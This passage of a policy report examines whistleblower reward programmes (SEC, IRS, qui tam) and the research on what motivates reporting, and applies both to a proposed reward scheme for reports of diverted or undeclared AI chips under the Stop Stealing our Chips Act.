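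Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) adds that three Supreme Court justices and some Fifth Circuit judges have shown interest in whether these provisions are constitutional. A Third Circuit appeal over a $1.64 billion award raised all three arguments, but has gone to mediation. Relators can keep suing for now. A new chip law that relied on them would face the same challenge, but a reward programme would avoid it because the agency itself brings the case.

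The current Act would also miss most hidden stockpiles because it mainly covers people who cheat the government out of money or property. An owner who leaves 1,000 chips off a declaration has not asked the government to pay for anything.

### What the annual figures leave out

| | SEC, fiscal year 2025 | IRS, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | About 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people | 5,660 submissions, which the IRS split into 14,926 claims, generally one per taxpayer |
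| Awards | 48 people, in 31 cases | 105 |
| Money | More than $60 million awarded; $170.2 million paid | $123.5 million paid |
| Collected in the rewarded cases | No total given | $474.7 million |
| Where informants were | Mostly the United States; the leading foreign sources were Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China | 4,352 in North America, 157 in Europe, 29 in Asia, 3 in Australia |
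| Average wait | None given | Several years in general; 48 days for larger awards after all requirements were met |

The SEC paid out far more than it awarded because at least $100 million went to people whose awards dated from earlier years. In July 2026 the IRS (2026) updated its totals since 2007 to more than $8 billion recovered and more than $1.4 billion awarded. It also said that a new online form had raised submissions to unprecedented levels.

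The $8 billion may overstate the value of the tips, since auditors could have found some of the same unpaid tax on their own. In fiscal year 2024, the IRS paid informants 26 per cent of the money it collected in rewarded cases. Before staff costs, the programme broke even if the IRS would have collected 74 per cent of that money without informants, and made a profit if it would have collected less. Neither agency's report estimates how much would have been collected without them.

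The SEC's examples suggest that how much informants contribute varies a great deal from case to case. One informant, who received about $2 million, prompted the SEC to investigate an ongoing fraud. Without that person, the SEC might have collected nothing or acted after the money was gone. A group that shared about $12 million helped widen an investigation that may well have produced some penalties without them.

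In 2024, the IRS rejected only nine claims on the grounds that its auditors already knew what the informant had told them. This is weak evidence that tips provide new information, because the auditors might have discovered it themselves a year later.

Other omissions make the programmes look less useful than they are. The IRS does not count money from a case until it has paid the award, and it was monitoring the collection of several billion dollars connected with informants' claims. The totals also exclude violations that people did not commit because they feared a colleague would report them.

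Penalties would be a poor measure of a chip programme's success. A tip that leads inspectors to 5,000 chips before anyone switches them on may be worth more than a large fine two years later. To judge the programme, an authority would need to record when each tip arrived and what the authority already knew, and estimate how soon its other methods would have found the site.

### Complaints about delay, refusals and lawyers

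The IRS had 31,852 open whistleblower claims in September 2024, 1,717 more than a year earlier. About 13,000 of them were waiting for a related case to finish. The IRS attributes most of the delay to audits, appeals and collection, which its Whistleblower Office does not control. It says processing times fell slightly in 2024 but expects them to rise again as the backlog ages.

Staff cuts are likely to make this worse. The number of IRS examination and collection staff fell by more than a third, from 27,217 in September 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to an inspector general's finding reported in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The Whistleblower Office grew from 49 employees to 84 during fiscal year 2024, but it depends on auditors elsewhere in the IRS to pursue the tips it receives.

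Most claims fail. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people, about 15 per cent of those who received a final decision, and refused the other 275. At the IRS, 700 of the 13,221 claims closed in 2024 (5 per cent) led to payment. The IRS found nothing it could act on in 73 per cent of the closed claims.

Poor tips are part of the reason. Some people send the IRS hundreds of claims based entirely on public information, and the SEC banned five claimants in 2025 after repeated frivolous applications. But the IRS also turned down 2,064 claims that it accepted were valid, almost three for each one it paid. In 1,451 cases the sums were too small to justify the staff time, and in the other 613 the legal deadline for assessing the tax had passed or was too close. BIS has a small enforcement budget and could easily end up in the same position.

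The SEC's whistleblower awards fell from $255 million in fiscal year 2024 to about $60 million in 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* calls the 2025 total the lowest since 2017 and reports that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the next quarter. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026) accuses the agency of making almost no effort to publicise its results.

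Much of this criticism comes from law firms that represent informants and want the programme to pay well. But in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, a partner at the firm who was the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, sees reason for "cautious optimism".

One bad year is also weak evidence of a change in policy, because a few large cases can dominate the total. The IRS paid $61.4 million for 418 awards in 2016 and $312.2 million for 217 awards in 2018. The SEC's annual report does not explain the fall, though it describes faster procedures for reviewing claims and says that frivolous claims slow down the rest. A quarter without any awards is harder to dismiss, since potential informants may read about it while deciding whether to risk their jobs.

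Critics also complain that a small group of specialist lawyers, some of them former SEC officials, takes too much of the business. McKessy, for example, moved from the SEC to a law firm, but this is not evidence of favouritism, and a former official may simply be good at recognising a useful tip. Neither agency breaks down its awards by law firm, so outsiders cannot check the complaint against the annual reports. The IRS says tax-confidentiality law allows it to publish only aggregate figures that identify nobody.

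The lawyers' incentives matter even without favouritism. Lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they have good reason to choose cases with large penalties that the government can collect. A warehouse worker who has seen forty racks go into an unmarked building may struggle to find a lawyer, and the SEC's rules don't allow anyone to claim a reward anonymously without one.

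## Evidence on what makes insiders report

A reward matters only if it leads someone to report who would otherwise have kept quiet or reported later. Researchers have tried to find out how often that happens by studying past whistleblowers, surveying employees, and comparing what people did when rewards were larger, smaller or absent.

### Famous whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) ask how an office enforcing AI rules, including export controls on chips, could attract tips. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 data fields, which typically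 took 90 to 180 minutes.

At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. At least 33 per cent had a grudge and 27 per cent a financial motive, often alongside the moral one. At least 57 per cent suffered retaliation, or 67 per cent if all the unclear cases are included, and four people received death threats. Only 13 per cent sought anonymity.

These cases can't establish that conscience makes people report or that money matters much less, because all 30 people reported and eventually had some success. If ten other employees knew about each violation and said nothing, and 87 per cent of them also thought it was wrong, conscience would be common among whistleblowers but wouldn't explain why they spoke up and their colleagues did not. Researchers have to study silent witnesses too to find out what would move them to report. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and they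 collected information about colleagues who stayed quiet, but it was too sparse to publish.

The 27 per cent is an even poorer guide to the value of rewards, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. The low figure for anonymity is probably due to the choice of cases, since an informant who stays anonymous is less likely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

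People who stood to gain money from reporting have also cited moral motives. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) studied 26 people who had brought qui tam suits. Beri and Baker report that the motives these people mentioned most were integrity, justice and altruism. The study was again limited to successful cases, and Bankhead (2010) notes that the researchers acknowledged that participants may have misremembered or given answers that made them look good.

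### Witnesses who kept quiet

A 2010 survey of US federal employees included people who knew of wrongdoing and did not report it. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analysed its 42,020 responses in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*. In the previous year, 3,770 respondents had seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity at their agency. Of these, 1,764 told someone who could act on it, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a journalist, and 1,312 did not report it. The researchers left out another 601 who had told only friends, family, co-workers or someone unspecified.

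They then tested which of 14 factors separated the people who reported from those who did not. Employees who cared more about fair treatment of people outside their organisation were more likely to report, while those who cared more about loyalty to the organisation were more likely to keep quiet. These moral concerns mattered more than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with recognition and rewards at work, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*. Training in how to report had a weaker link with the decision to report, but organisational factors like this were the only ones that predicted whether people reported inside or outside the agency.

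This is better evidence than a list of famous cases, but the respondents described their values after they had decided whether to report. Someone who has reported a superior may come to value fairness more. To deal with this problem, Dungan and colleagues ran a second, more controlled study online and again found the link with moral concerns. Neither result shows how conscience compares with a large payment for reporting, because the federal comparison covered only the ordinary rewards of a job.

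### Frauds with and without a reward

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) made that comparison between industries. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 from shareholder lawsuits that passed a series of filters, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases, the company had not revealed the problem itself. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

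Most of these employees had no reward available to them. The main exception was in health care, where the government is often the victim of fraud, so employees can bring qui tam suits. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries.

The paper tests three explanations for the gap other than money. Rewards might attract baseless accusations, but frivolous suits were less common in health care than elsewhere. Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, but those industries as a group had no more employee whistleblowers. Health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more people see what executives do. Flatter companies did have more employee whistleblowers, but the health-care effect remained after controlling for this.

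The percentages imply a sample of only about 20 health-care frauds, though, so two or three cases could change the 41 per cent figure substantially. The study also includes only detected frauds, and hospital employees may report out of concern for patients as well as for money.

#### When courts raised the reward

A larger study used changes in the law. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time three federal appeals courts made rulings that raised what a relator could expect to receive:

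- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the government's power to influence settlements in suits it had not joined.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit allowed damages above the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

Each ruling bound only the district courts in its own part of the country, so the researchers could remove the effect of national trends by comparing the change in those districts with the change elsewhere over the same years.

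Districts where the reward had gone up received 6.9 per cent more suits. The Justice Department's investigations became 36.5 per cent longer, and the share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 per cent. This suggests that the extra suits were not worthless, since the department should have dismissed worthless suits quickly. Employees did not become less likely to complain inside the company before they sued.

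This is the best evidence that money brings in useful reports, but the effect is modest. An average district received 2.88 suits a year, so a 6.9 per cent increase is about one more suit every five years. The rulings made an existing reward larger, and offering a reward for the first time may have a different effect. About 2,500 suits from the period were still under seal, so nobody outside the courts and the government can tell whether they followed the same pattern.

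#### What it costs to report

Dey and colleagues also followed whistleblowers after they sued and compared them with coworkers of the same sex, similar age and similar position. One, five and ten years later, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The researchers estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so these figures are approximate. They found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble.

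They estimated an expected reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of this loss. This is the chance of a settlement (18.5 per cent) multiplied by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's usual share (20 per cent). On these numbers, however, more than four in five whistleblowers get nothing, and the rest receive an average of $760,000 about four years after filing. A technician with rent to pay might reasonably refuse that gamble even though it is favourable on average.

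How common retaliation and anonymity appear to be depends on whom the researchers studied.

| | Beri and Baker | Dyck and colleagues | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | 30 well-known whistleblowers | Employees in 27 large corporate frauds | Employees who filed qui tam suits |
| Senior executives | At least 33% | No figure | Filed 4% of the suits |
| Concealed their identity | 13% | 37% in one passage, 45% in another | No figure |
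| Reported inside the organisation first | 50% | No figure | About 54% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% | 82% of those who gave their names | About 80% of those who had first complained internally |

Executives are much more common, and anonymity much rarer, among famous whistleblowers than among people who sue. Employees below management filed about 59 per cent of the suits, and warehouse workers and rack technicians are probably more like them than like the people on Wikipedia's list. The two higher figures for retaliation come largely from the whistleblowers' own accounts, and some of those whistleblowers had legal claims that depended on showing retaliation.

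Job protection on its own had no visible effect in the sample of corporate frauds. Congress strengthened it in 2002, but the share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping one's job does little to make up for being ostracised at work. However, the share exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent over the same period, which would lower the employees' share even if they reported as often as before.

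### Whether rewards deter violations

A reward programme may help mainly by deterring owners from hiding chips. Researchers cannot count violations that did not happen, so they measure deterrence indirectly.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found that after the SEC's whistleblower programme began, the estimated likelihood of fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent at newly exposed companies relative to a comparison group. Companies in the comparison group already faced a similar risk because certain states paid for reports of fraud at companies whose shares the state pension fund held. Berger and Lee estimated the likelihood of fraud using the F-score, a number calculated from a company's published accounts that rises with the likelihood of a misstatement. Their sample covered more than 1,800 companies between 2008 and 2014, according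 to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* An earlier dissertation by Lee found that the state laws themselves had reduced the likelihood of fraud by 7 per cent.

The F-score only estimates fraud, and a manager could lower it by hiding a fraud more skilfully. The SEC programme also introduced payments, anonymity and new protections together, so the study can't isolate the effect of the money. *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (Raleigh, 2024) has the same limitation. It compares companies by how much the programme raised the chance of a report. Where that chance rose more, insiders' profits on share purchases fell relative to the rest, and insiders made fewer sales before bad news.

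The largest estimate comes from Medicare, the US health programme for older people. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis calculates that whistleblower settlements of $1.9 billion deterred nearly $19 billion in further costs. In one of his cases, Tenet settled for $788 million over its "outlier" payments, the extra money Medicare pays for unusually expensive patients. Medicare was spending about $500 million a month on these payments at the time of the suit. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025), Leder-Luis reports that they then fell by more than half, while comparable Medicare payments fell less sharply or not at all. Outlier payments also fell at hospitals that had not been sued. But he studied successful suits, which were the most likely to deter other hospitals, so the tenfold return is probably too high for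 an average case.

Rewards may work better for some violations than others. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, analysed about 3,149 SEC enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025 that were large enough to qualify for an award. Cases involving poor corporate records accounted for about 60 per cent of the $55.8 billion in sanctions, and those involving insider trading for 1.2 per cent. They point out that the leading categories of violation leave records inside a company that an employee can find. The SEC does not reveal which cases began with a tip, so the pattern may owe more to the agency's priorities or the size of the penalties than to tips. Still, Raleigh's result suggests that a programme can discourage a violation that accounts for very little of its total sanctions.

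A chip stockpile usually leaves a paper trail too, but there is no equivalent of the F-score for detecting hidden chips. An authority that started paying rewards would therefore find it hard to tell whether owners were hiding fewer chips or hiding them more carefully.

### Whether payment displaces conscience

Some psychologists and lawyers worry that rewards will discourage people who would have reported without them, an effect researchers call motivational crowding out. Someone who sees reporting as a duty may not want colleagues to think they did it for the money, or may start to ask whether the reward is worth the trouble.

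Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, used a series of experimental surveys with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare the effects of four legal approaches: paying people who report, protecting them, obliging them to report, and making them liable if they do not. In some cases, offering money reduced reporting. A later experiment, *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, also found that financial incentives can discourage reporting in certain contexts.

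Rewards may also encourage people to delay reporting. Scheetz and Wall described frauds above and below the SEC's threshold for an award to office workers and managers, and found that awareness of the law seemed to increase their intention to delay. In follow-up interviews, people were confused about whether the threshold applied to the size of the fraud or the size of the sanctions. Someone who believes that the fraud itself must reach $1 million to qualify for an award has a reason to let it grow.

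Defenders of rewards can reply that such surveys and experiments mostly measure what people think they would do. Dungan and colleagues point out that people report less often than they say they would, and that the factors that predict an intention do not always predict the act. Evidence from real cases is more favourable to rewards. When the reward for qui tam suits went up, more suits were filed and they were no less sound. Employees also exposed a larger share of frauds in the one industry where they could expect to be paid. Niklas Wallmeier's review of experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report, but it found conflicting results on crowding out. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

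That is probably right for the total number of reports. But the court rulings cannot settle the matter, because any harm from paying for reports would already have happened when the reward was introduced. The industry comparison does cover the introduction of rewards, with about 20 health-care cases. Even a programme that increases reporting could lose some valuable witnesses. If it attracts 30 new informants and deters five, the authority gains 25 reports, but the five may have had the best documents.

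Atiq objects to incentives on different grounds, arguing that losing motives such as a sense of fairness is often regrettable in itself, regardless of how people then act. A government could accept this and still decide that finding a hidden cluster matters more.

### How large a reward should be in theory

Economists have also modeled the best reward, and in a 2009 model by Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur, it depends on why people report, as Beri and Baker note. A policy that suits one person may therefore do little for another. For example, a person who wants to stop the harm needs to believe that the authority will act, whereas a person with a grudge may care more about how severe the penalty is.

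*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) focuses on the personal harm whistleblowers suffer for reporting and the risk that they lie. As the harm increases, the authority must offer a larger reward to get the same reports. But when the harm is very severe, society is better off if the authority offers no reward. This could apply to a chip whistleblower scheme in a country that imprisons informants.

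Lies matter in this model because a false report has some chance of succeeding. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose an owner gains *G* by hiding chips and pays a fine *F* if caught. A true report leads to the fine with probability *p*, and a false report leads to a fine for an honest owner with probability *q*. Hiding chips costs *pF* on average and honesty costs *qF*, so the owner has a reason to be honest only if

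*G* < (*p* − *q*)*F*.

With a fine of $100 million, *p* at 40 per cent and *q* at 5 per cent, the threat deters any owner who would gain less than $35 million. If a larger reward raised *p* to 50 per cent but *q* to 20 per cent, that limit would fall to $30 million, so the larger reward would weaken deterrence. Beri and Baker infer that an office can tolerate thousands of false tips as long as it rarely acts on them.

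Telling true tips from false ones should be easier with chips than with accounting. An accusation of fraud can depend on what an executive intended, whereas an inspector can visit a building and count the servers. A guilty owner might use replicas to pass the count, but an honest owner should seldom fail it, so the main harm from false tips would be wasted inspection time.

Two other models suggest that rewards can be too large. In one, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), some employees will warn their employer first to prevent a crime, but beyond a certain reward most will go to the authority without telling their employer. Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, whose research is described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, argue that overly large rewards can reduce whistleblowing overall.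 The qui tam suits showed no sign of either problem, though the three rulings may not have raised rewards enough to reveal one.

Internal reports are also less clearly desirable here. An employee who tells the compliance office about chips missing from the company's declaration may get an honest mistake corrected within days, but if the company is hiding the chips deliberately, the report gives it time to move them.

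### How a hidden stockpile differs from a fraud

Most of this evidence comes from frauds against investors or the government, where an employee can usually name a victim. No one loses money when a company keeps 1,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. The harm is a risk that the chips will later contribute to something dangerous, and a warehouse worker may not know about that risk or believe in it. Concern for people outside the organisation distinguished federal employees who reported from those who did not, so a stockpile may give witnesses less reason to speak up.

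Loyalty may also be stronger. Staff may believe that the chips protect their company from a ruthless competitor, or their country from a rival that is also cheating. Someone who believes this has reasons of both conscience and loyalty to stay silent, so the finding that 87 per cent of famous whistleblowers had a moral motive gives no reason to expect such staff to report.

This weakens the case for relying on conscience, but it also weakens the objection that rewards displace moral motives. If a driver or a customs broker has no strong feelings about compute limits, a reward has little to displace, and it may be their only reason to report an address. People outside the company do respond to rewards. Of the 1,926 qui tam suits for which Dey and colleagues obtained court papers, 591 came from people who were not employees, including customers, contractors, competitors and suppliers. Contractors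 probably also feel less loyalty to the owner than permanent staff do, though none of these studies tests that directly.

The size of the reward is harder to apply to hidden chips. The expected $140,000 depends on large American companies and hospitals being able to pay large penalties. At $30,000 a chip, 1,000 hidden H100s are worth $30 million, so an established cloud company could probably pay a fine large enough to fund a generous award. A shell company that has already passed its chips on may have no assets left to collect. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, partly because they may be giving up lucrative careers. That reasoning fits an engineer at a leading AI developer better than a forklift driver, for whom even a small award could be worth several years' wages.

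Prompt reporting matters more for chips than for most frauds. At least two thirds of the famous whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the violation. That could be soon enough for chips that sit in storage for two years, but many of the Supermicro-linked servers allegedly went to China within about three weeks. An informant who waits to see whether the reward will grow could easily report after the chips have shipped.

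Witnesses also have to believe that somebody will act. In at least 40 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases, and perhaps as many as 83 per cent, people doubted this but reported anyway. Such doubt may well be more common among those who stayed silent. A freight clerk who has read that export-control inquiries stalled inside the Commerce Department has a good reason to keep quiet, and offering a larger share of a penalty that may never be imposed would do little to change that.

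## Writing a reward rule for reports of hidden chips

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create the proposed reward programme at BIS, is the closest available model for a rule that pays people who report hidden chips. The Senate passed one version on 20 May 2026, and there are competing versions in the House. All of them cover violations of export controls, so they would reward a report of diversion but not a report of chips that an owner bought lawfully and left off a declaration.

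### A report's route under the Senate text

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* defines a whistleblower as any individual, or group of individuals acting together, who gives the Commerce Secretary information about a possible export-control violation. In practice, BIS would handle the report. Foreign citizens qualify, so a driver in Malaysia could claim an award.

The Act denies rewards to federal employees acting within their duties and to individuals on three government lists: the Treasury's sanctions list, the Denied Persons List of people who have lost their export privileges, and the Entity List. A technician at a blacklisted company such as Megaspeed could still claim a reward, unless the technician is also on one of the lists.

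As at the SEC, the information must be original and voluntary. The Senate added the condition that BIS must not know the information "from any other source". An insider who first told a journalist might lose the award once BIS had read the article, because this condition lacks the exception that another clause makes for news reports based on the whistleblower's own account. The House versions add such an exception.

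Suppose a freight clerk in Malaysia sees crates of servers leaving for a forbidden destination. The clerk can report through a secure website or send an anonymous report by another route, with or without a lawyer. The SEC, by contrast, requires anonymous claimants to have a lawyer. But BIS can require the clerk's name before it pays, and it cannot pay unless the clerk submitted the information under penalty of perjury. The Act does not explain how an anonymous person would do that. Perhaps BIS could accept a sworn statement that a lawyer keeps until the clerk claims the reward.

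BIS then has 60 days to decide whether the report is credible. If it is, BIS must open a formal investigation and pursue it "with urgency", but there is no fixed deadline. BIS must update the clerk at least every 90 days, but it may leave out anything that would compromise the investigation, including its existence.

A deadline should encourage witnesses who have read about stalled inquiries at BIS. But 60 days is slow when many of the Supermicro-linked servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks. The website must accept reports of goods that are "about to be exported", yet BIS has the same 60 days to assess them. A chip rule should give BIS only a few days to assess reports of goods that have not yet left.

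If the report leads to a fine, the award is 10 to 30 per cent of the amount collected. BIS sets the percentage based on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information is. People who reported jointly split the award equally.

#### Compliance staff

The Act bars awards for information that people obtained through certain jobs. The bar applies to officers and directors who handle a company's internal processes for dealing with legal violations, employees of "an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits" for the violator, and some outside accountants. The quoted phrase fits an outside audit firm better than a company's own compliance team, so BIS would have to decide whether it covers people like Supermicro's compliance staff.

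The bar does not apply in three situations:

- The whistleblower reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm.
- The whistleblower reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation into the misconduct.
- At least 120 days have passed since the whistleblower told a supervisor, the audit committee or the chief legal or compliance officer.

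The exception for financial harm fits poorly, because diverting chips usually makes money for the seller and the damage is to national security. The exception for obstruction could well have covered Supermicro's compliance staff, since two of the accused allegedly steered the company's audits.

The Act is unclear about whether the 120 days must pass before the employee goes to BIS or only before BIS pays the reward. The first reading would pay compliance staff to wait 120 days while the chips leave. Under the second, almost everyone who first reported internally would qualify, because investigations take longer than that. The second reading is much better for finding hidden chips, and a drafter could adopt it in one sentence.

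The Act also probably contains a drafting error. It bars awards for information that someone got by breaking federal or state criminal law, but the exceptions lift the entire bar. Under a literal reading, an employee who stole files, told a supervisor and waited 120 days could still collect an award.

#### The fund

BIS would pay awards from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund in the Treasury. The fund would receive the fines that the Commerce Secretary collects in cases that began with, or depended on, a whistleblower's information. It could also pay for investigating reports and running the website. Once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, the fund could pay for other export enforcement. At the end of each year, BIS would keep enough for the awards it expected to pay, and the rest would go to the Treasury's general fund.

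Only fines from actions "brought by the Secretary" would enter the fund. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, and it has taken over the one against Megaspeed. A tip could therefore lead to a large criminal fine that adds nothing to the fund.

### The House versions and the bill's status

Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson announced a House bill in December 2025, and its cosponsors include the chairman and senior Democrat of the House select committee on China (Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr., 2025). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it with an amendment, 43 to 1, on 22 April 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June Kean proposed adding a revised text to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares the bill as Kean introduced it (U.S. House of Representatives,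 *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*) with the Senate text and his revision.

| | House bill as introduced | Senate text, May 2026 | Kean's revision, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to pay an award | "Shall pay" | "May pay" | "Shall pay" |
| Smallest fine that qualifies | More than $1 million | No minimum | More than $1 million |
| Award calculated from | Fine collected | Fine collected | Fine collected |
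| Individuals on the Entity List | Excluded | Excluded | Eligible |
| Violations before the Act | Covered, if the report comes after it | Not mentioned | Covered, if the report comes after it |
| Report under penalty of perjury | Not required | Required for an award | Not required |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Within 60 days, then every 180 | Within 90 days, then every 90 | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
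| Kept in the fund at year's end | $100 million or pending awards, whichever is greater | Estimated outstanding awards | $100 million or pending awards, whichever is greater |

As of early December 2026, none of these texts is law. Congress Docket shows that the House received the Senate bill on 21 May and held it at the desk without referring it to a committee. The year-end defence package is probably the quickest way left to pass it. But *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the three chip measures proposed for the package, and the reward programme did not appear to be among them. If the reward bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

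Senate appropriators had taken a smaller step earlier, in July 2025, when they called on the Commerce Department to report on a framework for such a programme, including eligibility, reward decisions and funding needs (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, 2025).

### A floor, discretion and forfeited property

The $1 million floor remains in Kean's revision but not in the Senate text. It would exclude few large diversions. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, so at $50,000 a chip, the maximum fine exceeds $1 million for more than ten chips. If BIS settled for 5 per cent of the maximum, a case would need more than 200 chips to exceed the floor.

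Even so, the floor could lead someone to wait for a second shipment before reporting the first. A fine of $900,000 would earn an informant nothing under the House texts and up to $270,000 under the Senate's. Having no floor seems better for chips, provided BIS can reject trivial claims.

The Senate's "may pay" gives BIS that power but goes much too far. BIS could decline to pay for a tip that led to a $200 million fine, because the 10 per cent minimum applies only once the agency decides to make an award. If an insider expects BIS to refuse half of all deserving claims, the offer is worth half as much to them. None of the three texts sets out an appeal against a refusal. "Shall pay" is a stronger promise, and a list of specific grounds for refusal could still let BIS reject trivial claims.

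Every version leaves a gap for forfeiture, in which the government takes ownership of property involved in a violation. The Senate text lists forfeiture among the results the programme is meant to reward, but an informant is eligible only if the tip leads to a fine, the award is a share of that fine, and only fines go into the fund. If BIS seizes $50 million worth of chips from a company with no money to pay a fine, the person who reported them gets nothing. The House texts cover forfeitures that bring net proceeds to the fund, but they too provide only for fines to go into it.

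This is a serious defect in a law about chips, because the chips may be the only valuable thing a smuggler leaves behind. Congress could fix it by calculating awards from fines plus the net proceeds of forfeited property, and paying both into the fund.

### What an informant could expect

If servers worth $390 million, the Singapore prosecutors' figure, had been diverted in breach of US rules, BIS could fine the violator up to $780 million. An award of 10 to 30 per cent of that maximum fine would be $78 million to $234 million. But the award depends on what BIS collects. If the violator were a trading company with $5 million in the bank, the award for the same tip would be $0.5 million to $1.5 million.

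The House committee also voted 44 to 0 in April for a bill to raise civil penalties. The bill would increase the maximum award but would not help an informant whose employer cannot pay even the current fine.

Whether an award is large enough depends on what the informant stands to lose. Let *L* be the pay an insider would lose through retaliation, *r* the chance of retaliation and *p* the chance of being paid. The award *A* that makes reporting break even is

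*A* = *rL* / *p*.

An engineer with a 60 per cent chance of losing $1.5 million in pay to retaliation has an expected loss of $900,000. If the chance of receiving an award is 10 per cent, the award must be $9 million to offset that loss. BIS would have to collect $30 million to fund it at the highest award rate, and $90 million at the lowest. The $1.5 million award from the trading company would have an expected value of only $150,000 to the engineer.

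Legal fees and delay also raise the award an engineer needs. If a lawyer takes 30 per cent, the award must be almost $13 million. Without that fee, but with the award arriving four years later, an engineer who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year needs about $11 million.

A warehouse worker who risks $100,000 in lost pay needs a reward of only $600,000 at the same odds, which is 30 per cent of a $2 million fine. Rewards from modest fines may therefore be large enough for warehouse and freight staff even when they are far too small for engineers.

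Under this formula, an authority can encourage reports by making payment more likely or retaliation less likely, as well as by offering a larger share. Raising the engineer's chance of payment from 10 to 30 per cent would cut the break-even award from $9 million to $3 million. Reducing the chance of retaliation from 60 to 20 per cent would have the same effect, and doing both would cut the award to $1 million. These percentages are guesses, though the low settlement rate of qui tam suits suggests that 10 per cent is not absurdly low. The calculations also leave out conscience, which leads some people to report even at a loss.

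### From diversion to declarations

To use the Act for a declaration regime, a legislature would first have to make it a violation to leave chips off a declaration, with a fine that rises with the number or value of the undeclared chips. It would also have to change the rule on original information, because an authority may already have a building's electricity records without having noticed anything odd. The authority should not be able to refuse an award by claiming it already knew if nobody had acted on the records before the tip.

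The informant also should not have to identify a violation, since few witnesses know what the owner declared. The award should depend on whether the report led inspectors to undeclared chips.

#### Fixed payments

A share of a fine is a poor reward when the owner has no money, or when the authority cares more about securing chips than punishing anyone. A fixed payment for each chip that inspectors confirm avoids both problems. At 2 per cent of the price, an informant would receive $500 for each $25,000 chip, or $5 million for 10,000 chips.

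The table applies three formulas to hypothetical stockpiles. It assumes that forfeited chips sell for half their original price unless the authority destroys them.

| Case | 10–30% of the fine collected | 10–30% of the fine and forfeited chips | 2% of the chips' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company, 10,000 chips, pays $100 million | $10–30 million | $22.5–67.5 million | $5 million |
| Shell company, 10,000 chips, pays $5 million | $0.5–1.5 million | $13–39 million | $5 million |
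| Shell company, 500 chips, pays nothing | Nothing | $0.6–1.9 million | $250,000 |
| Owner pays nothing, authority destroys 10,000 chips | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

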